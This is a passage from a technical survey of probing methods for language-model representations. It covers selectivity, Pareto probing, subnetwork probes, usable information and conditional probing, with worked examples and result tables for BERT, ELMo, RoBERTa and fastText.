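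selectivity = H_q(C | R) − H_q(T | R)

estimated gain = H_q(T | c(R)) − H_q(T | R)

Both measures subtract the probe's cross-entropy on the real task, so they differ only in the baseline. They rank probes in the same order if the difference between the two baselines is the same for every probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that if the control task and the control function are both perfectly random, the two baselines differ only by terms that depend on the label frequencies and the randomisation. The control task's labels are then independent of the representation, and the control function's output is independent of the tags, so no control probe can do better than predicting from the label frequencies alone.

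Neither assumption fits the original methods. Pimentel and colleagues' control function deliberately keeps the word's identity, and once the fastText vectors are known, only 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of tag entropy in English remain. Hewitt and Liang's control labels are fixed by word type, which can be recovered from the representation. Selectivity in bits still has the form given earlier, I(T; R) + KL_C − KL_T plus a constant, where KL_C and KL_T are the probe's divergences on the control task and the real task. I(C; R) is zero for independent labels but equals H(C), its maximum, for every representation that preserves word identity, so only the constant changes, from H(C) − H(T) to −H(T).

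However, fixing labels by word type changes what KL_C measures. With independent labels, it is close to zero for any probe that has learned the label frequencies. With fixed labels, a perfect probe would have no uncertainty, so KL_C is the probe's entire cross-entropy on the control task and measures how badly the probe has memorised the random labels. The corresponding term in the gain measures how badly a probe has learned real tags from word vectors. Both terms may be large for a very small probe, but they need not rise and fall together, so the criteria are not equivalent even though the formulas for the two errors look alike.

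Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment does not support the claim. They reported low rank correlations, 0.09 to 0.16, between selectivity measured in accuracy and gain measured in bits, two quantities that differ in both the control and the unit of measurement. A direct test would measure selectivity and gain in the same unit, either bits or accuracy, but the published table does not include this comparison.

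Their plots show the two criteria agreeing on some broad recommendations. Under both, a little weight decay helped, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear ones on BERT's vectors. This agreement is useful in practice, but it is much weaker than equivalence between the criteria.

### Finite data, floors and ceilings

Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original researchers, revised the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They called the equal-information result rather unintuitive and wrote that the 2020 analysis had not adequately accounted for the amount of data. They observed that with unlimited data and computation, there would be no reason to use a pretrained network.

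Pimentel and Cotterell proposed measuring information relative to a learner that starts with prior beliefs and has seen N labelled examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is the learner's cross-entropy without the representation minus its cross-entropy with it. The measure can be negative, because a learner with few examples may draw wrong conclusions from a complicated vector. Processing can also increase it, so BERT's output can be more informative to the learner than the sentence itself. They found that with very little data, the learner predicted worse using BERT's vectors than using tag frequencies alone. With more data, the measure can approach ordinary mutual information if the learner's possible beliefs include the true probabilities.

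The data-processing inequality still has a use as an upper limit on probe scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The floor does the same job as Pimentel and colleagues' control function. Garg measures prediction by R², the share of variance explained, and reports

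(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, small Transformers learned to combine the results of several studies without being told how much the true effects varied between them. Garg probed the largest Transformer for the studies' total precision, which depends on that variation. When the data changed so that random error within the studies dominated, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the lower score does not show that the representation got worse.

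Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models, on geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and user demographics. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others. For real data the ceiling is only an estimate, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio in favor of the simplest probe and Pimentel and colleagues in favor of the most expressive one. Its experiments reconstruct patches of the input to each probed layer, first with a linear decoder and then with a series of larger ones, to show how much more a larger decoder can recover.

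## Pareto probing of accuracy and complexity

In April 2020, Pimentel and colleagues advised researchers to use the most accurate probe they could find. By October, three of them and Naomi Saphra were arguing in *Pareto Probing* that researchers should instead train many probes, from very simple to very complex, and report how accuracy changes with complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues argued against judging representations by probe accuracy alone or by probe simplicity alone. Accuracy alone is not enough because, by the equal-information theorem, a perfect probe on BERT measures how well the sentence determines the tags and reveals nothing about BERT. Simplicity alone favours one-hot vectors, which have one component for each word type, with a 1 for the word in question and 0s elsewhere. These vectors encode only the word's identity. Yet in Pimentel and colleagues' tests with only the simplest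 linear probes, one-hot vectors gave more accurate predictions than BERT in all five languages.

### The frontier and its hypervolume

Each trained probe has an accuracy and a complexity, so a researcher can plot it as a point. One probe dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and is either more accurate or simpler. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe dominates.

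Pimentel and colleagues compare representations by reducing each frontier to one number, the hypervolume, a measure from research on optimising several goals at once. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two goals, this size is an area. For probes, the reference point is the worst possible result, zero accuracy at the highest complexity.

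Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and three probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 and accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85. None of them dominates another, and the hypervolume is

(0.3 − 0.1) × 0.60 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.80 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.85 = 0.695

This is the best accuracy available within a given complexity limit, averaged over all limits from 0 to 1. A fourth probe with a complexity of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.78 would not change the average, because the second probe is both simpler and more accurate.

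If one frontier dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume, but a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. Suppose a second representation has only one useful probe, with a complexity of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.74. Its hypervolume is 0.95 × 0.74, or 0.703, slightly more than the first representation's 0.695, although its best accuracy is 11 points lower.

The ranking also depends on where the complexity scale ends. If the researcher doubled the maximum, every complexity in the example would halve, and the first representation would score 0.773 and the second 0.722, reversing their order. This matters in practice because one of the paper's complexity measures, the nuclear norm, has no upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400 for their simpler tasks and at 700 for parsing.

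### Four measures of complexity

Two of the measures apply to linear probes and concern the matrix A in softmax(Ah + b). The rank of A is the number of independent directions in the representation that affect the probe's scores. With 16 tags and vectors of 768 components, an unrestricted A has 12,288 entries, but a rank-5 A can be specified with 3,895 numbers.

The nuclear norm is the sum of A's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of these values above zero. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, describe the nuclear norm as the best convex approximation of the rank for matrices whose singular values do not exceed 1. It is also easy to use in training, where the researcher adds λ times the nuclear norm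 to the probe's cross-entropy. A larger λ gives a simpler probe.

The other two measures also work for MLPs, because they test how much a probe can memorise. The researcher shuffles the labels among the tokens, trains a probe with the same architecture and settings on the shuffled data, and records its accuracy on that training data. A probe that fits most of the shuffled labels counts as complex. In the fully shuffled version, the researcher also scrambles the words of each sentence before running it through the network, so the input has no ordinary grammar.

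Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every token of a word type the same random label, so a probe can use the labels it memorises to label the same words in new text. When the labels are shuffled token by token, two occurrences of "love" can have different labels. Nothing the probe learns about them carries over to new text, so only its accuracy on the training data is informative.

As a side effect, token-level shuffling favours fastText. Suppose a word occurs four times and the shuffled labels are noun, noun, verb and adjective. FastText gives all four tokens the same vector, so no probe can label more than two of them correctly. BERT's vectors differ from sentence to sentence, so a large enough probe can memorise all four labels. The same MLP can therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT, which raises fastText's hypervolume even when the probes are equally accurate on the real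 task.

### The nuclear norm and the Gaussian prior

Pimentel and colleagues also linked the nuclear norm to a Gaussian prior on the probe's weights, which would have given the penalty a Bayesian justification, but the equivalence fails as written. The link depends on the trace of AᵀA, which appears in the logarithm of such a prior. This trace is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of A, and it equals the sum of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 3 and 4, the trace is 9 + 16 = 25, while the nuclear norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and its square is 49.

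A Gaussian prior on A corresponds to weight decay, which shrinks all the singular values but rarely makes any of them zero. A nuclear norm penalty tends to set the small ones to zero, which lowers the rank. The error does not affect the experiments, because Pimentel and colleagues trained their probes with the nuclear norm.

A result from Recht and colleagues suggests a repair. If a matrix is written as a product of two factors, chosen to minimize the sum of their squared Frobenius norms, then half that sum equals the nuclear norm of the matrix. In the example, each factor has singular values of √3 and √4, so each squared norm is 7, and so is half their sum. A researcher who put a Gaussian prior on each factor of A and looked for the most probable factors would therefore be applying a nuclear norm penalty to A.

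### Part of speech in five languages

Pimentel and colleagues ran their experiments on Universal Dependencies corpora in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, one-hot vectors and random vectors that were fixed for each word type. For English, they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa, two later relatives of BERT. For each language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with different nuclear norm penalties, 50 linear probes with limited rank, and 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units. The table gives the hypervolumes for linear probes on the part-of-speech task.

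| Language | Nuclear norm: BERT | Nuclear norm: fastText | Nuclear norm: one-hot | Rank: BERT | Rank: fastText | Rank: one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

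According to the paper, fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish under the nuclear norm, with higher accuracy at any complexity. One-hot vectors cannot dominate BERT alone, because their hypervolume is smaller than BERT's in all three languages. The claim can therefore only be true of the two together, presumably with one-hot vectors ahead among the simplest probes and fastText ahead among the rest.

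The success of one-hot vectors with very simple probes is also partly due to the experiment's design. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other representations fixed but trained a table of vectors for the one-hot words along with the probe. The table can store what the probe learns about each word, but the nuclear norm is computed only on the matrix A. Training can also make A smaller by making the vectors in the table larger, which lowers the norm. The size of the vectors doesn't affect the rank, and when complexity is measured by rank, one-hot vectors do worse than both BERT and fastText in every language.

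FastText leads BERT in three of the five languages (Basque, Finnish and Turkish) under the nuclear norm, but only in Turkish under the rank. This surprising result therefore depends a good deal on the choice of measure, although Pimentel and colleagues describe the two sets of results as showing a similar trend.

With MLPs, the simplest probes were about as accurate as the most complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a task to be informative. As further evidence, they built a dictionary that gives each word its most frequent tag. This dictionary was correct for 86 per cent of tokens in English and Basque, 87 per cent in Finnish, 83 per cent in Turkish and 72 per cent in Marathi. For dependency labels, a similar dictionary of word pairs was correct 58 to 68 per cent of the time.

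### Full dependency parsing

Pimentel and colleagues proposed full dependency parsing as a harder task. The probe has to find the head of every word in a sentence, which gives the whole grammatical tree. They adapted an existing parser and removed its LSTM, so that all information about context had to come from the representations. One MLP transforms each word's vector for its role as a possible head, and another transforms it for its role as a dependent. If the results for words i and j are uᵢ and vⱼ, the score for i as the head of j is

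uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

where W is a trained matrix. A softmax over all the words in the sentence turns the scores into probabilities. The accuracy is the share of words for which the parser finds the correct head. To measure complexity, the researchers shuffled the heads within each sentence.

The table gives hypervolumes under the shuffled-label measure for this task and the two easier ones.

| Language | Part of speech: BERT | Part of speech: fastText | Dependency labels: BERT | Dependency labels: fastText | Parsing: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: random vectors |
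|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

BERT does better relative to fastText on parsing than on part of speech in all five languages. In English, its lead grows from 0.04 to 0.17. In Marathi, it still trails by 0.02, but the corpus is so small that this difference means little.

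Pimentel and colleagues write in their abstract that the parsing results "conform closer to accepted rankings among contextual word representations". The results put contextual representations above fastText in four languages. The evidence for the ranking among contextual representations is weaker. In English, ALBERT and BERT tie at 0.57, and RoBERTa, which usually beats BERT on language benchmarks, scores 0.54.

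### Whether easy tasks are the problem

Agreement with accepted rankings is also a doubtful way to judge a probing task. If researchers keep only the tasks on which BERT wins, they can no longer use probing to discover that BERT is worse at something.

FastText may have a real advantage in Turkish. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) compared representations by their Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe family assigns to the observed labels, averaged over a prior on the probe's weights. FastText did better than BERT in Turkish on all four single-word properties they tested (part of speech, tense, number and case), while BERT did better on dependency labels in all six languages. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText's handling of suffixes. A word-level vector can do well on part of speech because a word's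 own form can be the best evidence for it.

The case for harder tasks is stronger if the aim is to find out what BERT learns about context, because a task that a dictionary can mostly solve leaves little room for context to help. But harder tasks also need more capable probes. On parsing, linear probes did worse than MLPs, and the parser has two MLPs and a trained matrix that it can use to work out grammatical relations. This again raises the question of whether good results come from the representation or the probe.

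Another option is to keep the easy task but remove the test items that a probe could label by exact memorisation of the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) found in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that such items made up 89.73 per cent of the part-of-speech test set in the English Web Treebank, which Pimentel and colleagues also used. On the remaining items, a linear probe was right 79.74 per cent of the time with BERT and 25.93 per cent with an untrained copy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that ordinary probes can distinguish trained from untrained networks once the memorisable items are removed, and questioned whether description-length probes are necessary.

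The filter probably removes more than they describe. They define the memorisable items as those that occur in the training data with only one label. A dictionary would get all of these right, yet Pimentel and colleagues' dictionary scored 86 per cent on the English corpus. The filter therefore seems to also remove words that occur with several tags. If so, the remaining items are mostly words missing from the training data. An untrained network gives the probe little help with new words, but fastText might do well on them because it can use their spelling. The filtered test shows that training matters, but not that BERT's use of context does.

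Filtering also made little difference on the task closest to parsing, deciding whether two given words have a grammatical link. On the English Web Treebank, the linear probe scored 66.54 per cent with BERT and 62.66 with the untrained copy, while an MLP scored 79.26 and 72.65. A difficult grammatical task does not by itself produce a large gap. The form of the question also matters, since the parser has to choose one head from the whole sentence, while this probe only has to answer yes or no.

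### Families, trained probes and the layers of ELMo

*Pareto Probing* describes how to measure complexity as an open problem and sorts the possible measures by two distinctions. A measure can apply to a whole family of probes or to one trained probe. It can also describe either capacity, meaning which functions the probe can represent, or bias, meaning which of those functions training is likely to find.

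Limiting a probe's rank restricts the capacity of the probe family, while a nuclear norm penalty leaves the capacity unchanged but biases training towards simple solutions. Shuffled labels and selectivity both estimate a family's capacity under particular training settings. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity, two classical measures of capacity from learning theory, differ in the inputs they consider. The former allows for the worst possible set of inputs, while the latter uses the observed inputs.

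These choices can determine which layer of ELMo ranks higher. *Pareto Probing* has no experiment on ELMo, but Hewitt and Liang's results allow a rough comparison. If complexity depends only on the probe's design, as the number of weights does, the linear probes for the two layers are equally complex, and so are the MLPs. Layer 1 gives higher accuracy with both types of probe, so it dominates layer 2.

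The result changes if complexity means how well the probe memorises random labels from a given layer. With control accuracy as a proxy for this, the linear probe's complexity is 0.712 on layer 1 and 0.652 on layer 2, and the MLP's is 0.928 and 0.882. Neither layer dominates the other, and the hypervolume is 0.28 for layer 1 and 0.34 for layer 2. Pareto probing thus reproduces the disagreement between accuracy and selectivity, which the researcher settles by choosing a measure of complexity.

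Immer and colleagues criticise the method for this dependence and say that their own does not share it. For each representation, they choose the probe and the strength of weight decay that give the highest evidence. The candidates include linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers. The evidence is lower for probes that are too simple to explain the labels and for probes that could explain almost any labels, so no separate measure of complexity is needed. However, it still depends on the priors the researcher includes in the set, as codelength does.

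Their experiments show that simplicity and linearity are different. For single words and dependency labels, the best probe on an informative representation was usually nonlinear. Linear probes could also overfit, and in English part-of-speech tagging the best ones had many weights close to zero. Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones. That was a fairly easy test, because their random vectors contained at most the word's identity, whereas the untrained networks that had worried Zhang and Bowman also preserve information about neighbouring words.

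### Subnetwork probes

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, reduced complexity by removing parts of the network instead of adding a large classifier. They kept BERT's weights at their trained values and searched for a subset that performs the task when all the other weights in BERT's layers are set to zero. A small trained classifier, the head, turns the output into labels.

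Each weight, or group of weights, has a mask between 0 and 1. During training, the mask depends on a random number u between 0 and 1 and a trainable parameter θ:

s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which gives values between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply s moves towards either end. Cao and colleagues stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clip it to between 0 and 1, so the mask is often exactly 0 or 1. Because s changes smoothly with θ, they can train the masks by gradient descent. They also penalize the probability that a mask is above zero, which favours removing weights.

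They compared these probes with a one-hidden-layer MLP, on BERT and on two partly or wholly random copies of it. The table gives accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, the share of words correctly attached and labelled for parsing, and F1 for named entities, all as percentages.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
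| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

According to the abstract, the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the MLP probe on trained models and less accurate on random ones. The result for trained models holds for all three tasks. On random models, the subnetwork probe is clearly less accurate for named entities, but for parsing it is less accurate only when the whole model is random. For part of speech, it is more accurate than the MLP on both random models. Choosing which weights to remove is itself a way of learning a task, and other researchers have used it in place of fine-tuning.

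Cao and colleagues measured complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit the probe. Each mask takes one bit, and each MLP weight takes between 1 and 32, depending on its precision. In the coarsest version, a single mask switches a whole matrix on or off, and they count 72 of these matrices in BERT. With 72 bits, the subnetwork probe was still accurate on part of speech and parsing, while the MLP's accuracy had already fallen sharply when its budget was cut to about 20,000 bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every budget they tested, so it Pareto-dominates the MLP.

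However, the bit count leaves out the head. For 17 parts of speech, a linear head on BERT's 768-component vectors has about 13,000 weights, which would take far more than 72 bits to describe. Both probes have a head, so the omission does not directly favour either. But the head alone is an ordinary linear probe, which this method would count as zero bits, and the comparison does not include it. The smallest MLPs are a poor substitute because they reduce the representation to one or two dimensions before it reaches the head.

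The masks also show which layers contain the weights a task depends on. In trained BERT, the weights that remained for part of speech were in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for named entities were higher still. In the copy with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly. This fits the view that lower layers handle simpler grammar, although the result is about BERT's weights, while the question about ELMo is about the vectors at one layer. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same masks and rounds each one to 0 or 1 after training.

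### Simple probes on random features

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple probes where possible and to compare them with probes on random representations. The comparison is important because a probe can easily recover a property that the model hasn't learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from a large enough set of random nonlinear features. Each feature is a different function of the input, and the probe only needs to find a suitable weighted sum of them.

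In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe could already recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 output features, just as it could from a trained network. The networks differed when the researchers instead predicted the features from the variables. With 1,024 features, the variables explained 99 per cent of the variation in a network trained with weight decay, but only about 20 per cent in the untrained one. A probe could therefore read the variables from the untrained network even though they accounted for only a small part of what its features represented.

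Kutluozen and colleagues then examined six pretrained vision models and found more structure than in random features, but much less than if the probed variables had dominated the representation. A low-complexity probe therefore shows that a property is easy to read, but the property may still be a minor part of the network's representation.

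## Information usable by a limited reader

The equal-information theorem assumes a reader who can compute any function of a representation. No real probe can do this, and Pimentel and colleagues accepted in 2020 that a network might make grammar easier to extract without adding any information about it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already provided a way to define ease of extraction outside probing, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by measuring information relative to a reader who can use only certain functions. Two later proposals adapted the idea to probing. Conditional probing also gives the reader a baseline representation, and Bayesian mutual information limits the number of labelled examples the reader has seen.

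### Usable information

Let V be a probe family, such as all linear probes. Each probe f in V can predict the tag T either from the representation R or without any input. The reader's uncertainty about the tag is the lowest cross-entropy that probes in the family can reach:

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f(T | R)], over all probes f in V

The symbol "inf" stands for the infimum, or greatest lower bound, because probes may get closer and closer to a value without reaching it. H_V(T) is the corresponding quantity for probes that receive no input. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

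I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If a probe in the family gives a particular set of probabilities for one input, the family must also contain a probe that gives the same probabilities for every input. The reader can then always ignore the representation, so usable information is never negative. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can all be zero.

The amount of usable information depends on the choice of family. Suppose a representation has two components, each independently equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a word is a noun if the two are equal and a verb if they differ. The representation determines the tag, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the components helps to tell nouns from verbs, so the best linear probe gives each tag a probability of 50 per cent, and the usable information for linear probes is zero. An MLP can combine the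 components nonlinearly, so the usable information for MLPs is 1 bit. If the network's next layer replaced the two components with their product, the usable information for linear probes would also be 1 bit.

Without a limit on the family of probes, usable information becomes mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy is H(T | R) plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. If the family contains all possible functions, one of them outputs the true probabilities and has zero divergence, so H_V(T | R) equals H(T | R). H_V(T) equals H(T) for the same reason, so usable information equals H(T) − H(T | R), which is I(T; R).

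Xu and colleagues use encryption to explain why processing can create usable information. In their example, a document is encrypted with an RSA public key. A reader with unlimited computation could work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with the document's topic. A reader limited to ordinary text classification methods can learn almost nothing about the topic from the encrypted text but a good deal from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that reader.

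Processing can increase the information a limited reader can use, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to this reader. For example, decrypting a text helps a limited reader that can't decrypt it, but gives nothing new to an unlimited reader, which could have decrypted the text itself. For the same reason, a deeper layer of a network can contain more usable information about part of speech than an earlier one.

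Usable information can also distinguish cases that have the same mutual information. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to recover the order of frames in videos of moving handwritten digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to infer the order. With usable information, taking a neural image model as the reader, they recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

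Another advantage is that usable information is easier to estimate. Mutual information between high-dimensional variables is notoriously hard to measure, but Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error for a restricted family. With N examples, and with log-probabilities between −B and B, the error is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

4 × (Rademacher complexity of the family) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

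The complexity term typically also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound. A simpler family has a smaller complexity term. The bound covers only sampling error and assumes that training finds the best probe in the family for the sample.

All of these results depend on the chosen reader. Xu and colleagues tested networks trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family of neural classifiers. On three datasets, the networks hid it well from that family but often failed to hide it from others. A claim that a representation contains no usable information about gender is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the classifier family.

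Researchers now also use the measure to study text itself. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied it to more than six million product listings on Etsy, with a fine-tuned language model as the reader. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about whether an AI agent would select the product. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use. Frey and Ethayarajh also point out that when the family of functions is as large as a language model, there is no guarantee that training has found the best one.

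### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues brought usable information into probing in 2021. Training a probe to minimize cross-entropy searches for the function that defines H_V(T | R), and the probe's cross-entropy on held-out text estimates that quantity. An ordinary probing experiment therefore estimates usable information if the researcher reports cross-entropy instead of accuracy.

Researchers usually compare a representation with a baseline, such as the word layer, by training a separate probe on each and subtracting one score from the other. This can mislead when the representation and the baseline contain different information about the property being probed.

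Suppose that half of all tokens are the word "love", which is a noun or a verb equally often. A quarter are "the", always a determiner, and a quarter are "of", always a preposition. The four tags are equally common, so their entropy is 2 bits. The baseline identifies the word, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the tag for "love" and none for the other words, or 0.5 bits on average. The representation is a single symbol that distinguishes the noun "love" from the verb but is random for "the" and "of". On its own it leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Subtracting this from the baseline's uncertainty gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 bit, which makes the representation look worse than useless even though it supplies exactly the noun–verb distinction that the baseline lacks.

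In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline B. The input to the first is B joined to a vector of zeros, and the input to the second is B joined to the representation R. The zeros only keep the inputs the same size, and any constant would do. The result is the difference in cross-entropy, which estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In the example, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. The value is the same whether or not the representation repeats what the baseline already provides.

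The two methods would agree for an unlimited reader whenever the representation determines the baseline, as it does in Pimentel and colleagues' gain over word identity, but they can differ for a limited reader. A deep layer may still determine the word but store it in a form that the probe cannot read. With separate probes, that layer then scores lower because its probe misses information that the word layer could have supplied.

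### ELMo and RoBERTa after conditioning

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on English text with linear probes, using each model's word layer as the baseline. The sentiment data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the data for the other properties came from OntoNotes. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

| Property | Separate probes: layer 1 | Separate probes: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
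|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine-grained English tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With 17 tags, layer 1's lead in part of speech falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits once the probes for both layers also have the word layer. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that layer 1 might owe its higher accuracy to easier access to word identity.

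With the fine-grained tags, the remaining lead is only 0.01 bits. Because the published figures are rounded to two decimals, the lead before rounding could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02. But for dependency labels, layer 1 keeps most of its advantage, 0.13 of 0.18 bits.

The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. The next table shows the uncertainty, in bits, that remains when the probe receives a layer alone and when it receives that layer joined to the word layer (layer 0). Lower values are better.

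| RoBERTa layer | Part of speech: alone | Part of speech: joined | Dependency labels: alone | Dependency labels: joined | Sentiment: alone | Sentiment: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.335 | 1.468 | 1.466 | 0.643 | 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.827 | 0.763 | 0.645 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
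| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.583 | 0.563 |

When each layer is probed alone, RoBERTa appears to lose information about part of speech after layer 4, with uncertainty 0.044 bits higher at layer 12 than at layer 4. When the probe also has the word layer, the increase is only 0.007 bits. The later layers make the word's own contribution harder to extract but keep nearly all the information that context added. For dependency labels, adding the word layer reduces the loss between layers 4 and 12 only from 0.119 to 0.089 bits, and for sentiment it hardly changes the pattern.

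The sentiment results at layer 4 also give an idea of the error in these estimates. The probe does slightly worse with the word layer (0.549) than without it (0.545), which in theory cannot happen because the probe could ignore the extra input. The error is probably smaller for part of speech, which has a label for every word rather than one per sentence, but a difference of 0.01 bits between ELMo's layers should still be interpreted with caution.

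Another problem, according to Garg, is that the conditional gain also depends on the data. In the experiment on combining the results of several studies, the gain over the simple inputs, measured as a share of variance, fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed. The most that a linear probe could have gained from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation supplied about 95 per cent of the possible gain in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the representation became worse.

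### The reply to the equal-information theorem

Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that probing may be meaningless. Their example is a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. It has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, yet nobody would consider the two equally useful. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing. BERT, like decryption, makes existing information easier to use, and mutual information does not measure that contribution.

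This reply makes every result depend on a probe family, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. If a researcher uses linear probes, the experiment tests whether a weighted sum of the components is enough to read part of speech. An MLP may rank the layers differently without contradicting the linear probes' ranking, because it tests a different hypothesis. This position is consistent, but the phrase "layer 1 represents part of speech better" has no meaning until someone specifies the probe family.

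Usable information also leaves out the effort of learning the probe. It is defined by the best probe in the family, whether finding that probe takes a hundred labels or a million. Voita and Titov's codelength includes this effort, so Hewitt and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. They note that a researcher could also calculate codelengths conditionally, by giving the probe the baseline each time.

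### Bayesian mutual information

In revising the 2020 theory, Pimentel and Cotterell made the amount of labelled data part of the definition. Their reader starts with a prior over the weights of a probe and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing N labelled examples, d_N. Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

where each H_θ is the cross-entropy of the reader's current predictions. The average is over what actually occurs, not over what the reader expects, so a reader with false beliefs can lose information by looking at R.

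Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two unrelated variables. With two classes, it works as follows. Each variable takes the values 1 and 2 equally often, so the reader's uncertainty about the first is 1 bit, and the second does nothing to reduce it. However, the reader wrongly believes that the two tend to match. After seeing a 1, it gives the other variable a probability of 2/3 of being 1 and 1/3 of being 2. Its cross-entropy becomes

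−½ log₂(2/3) − ½ log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits

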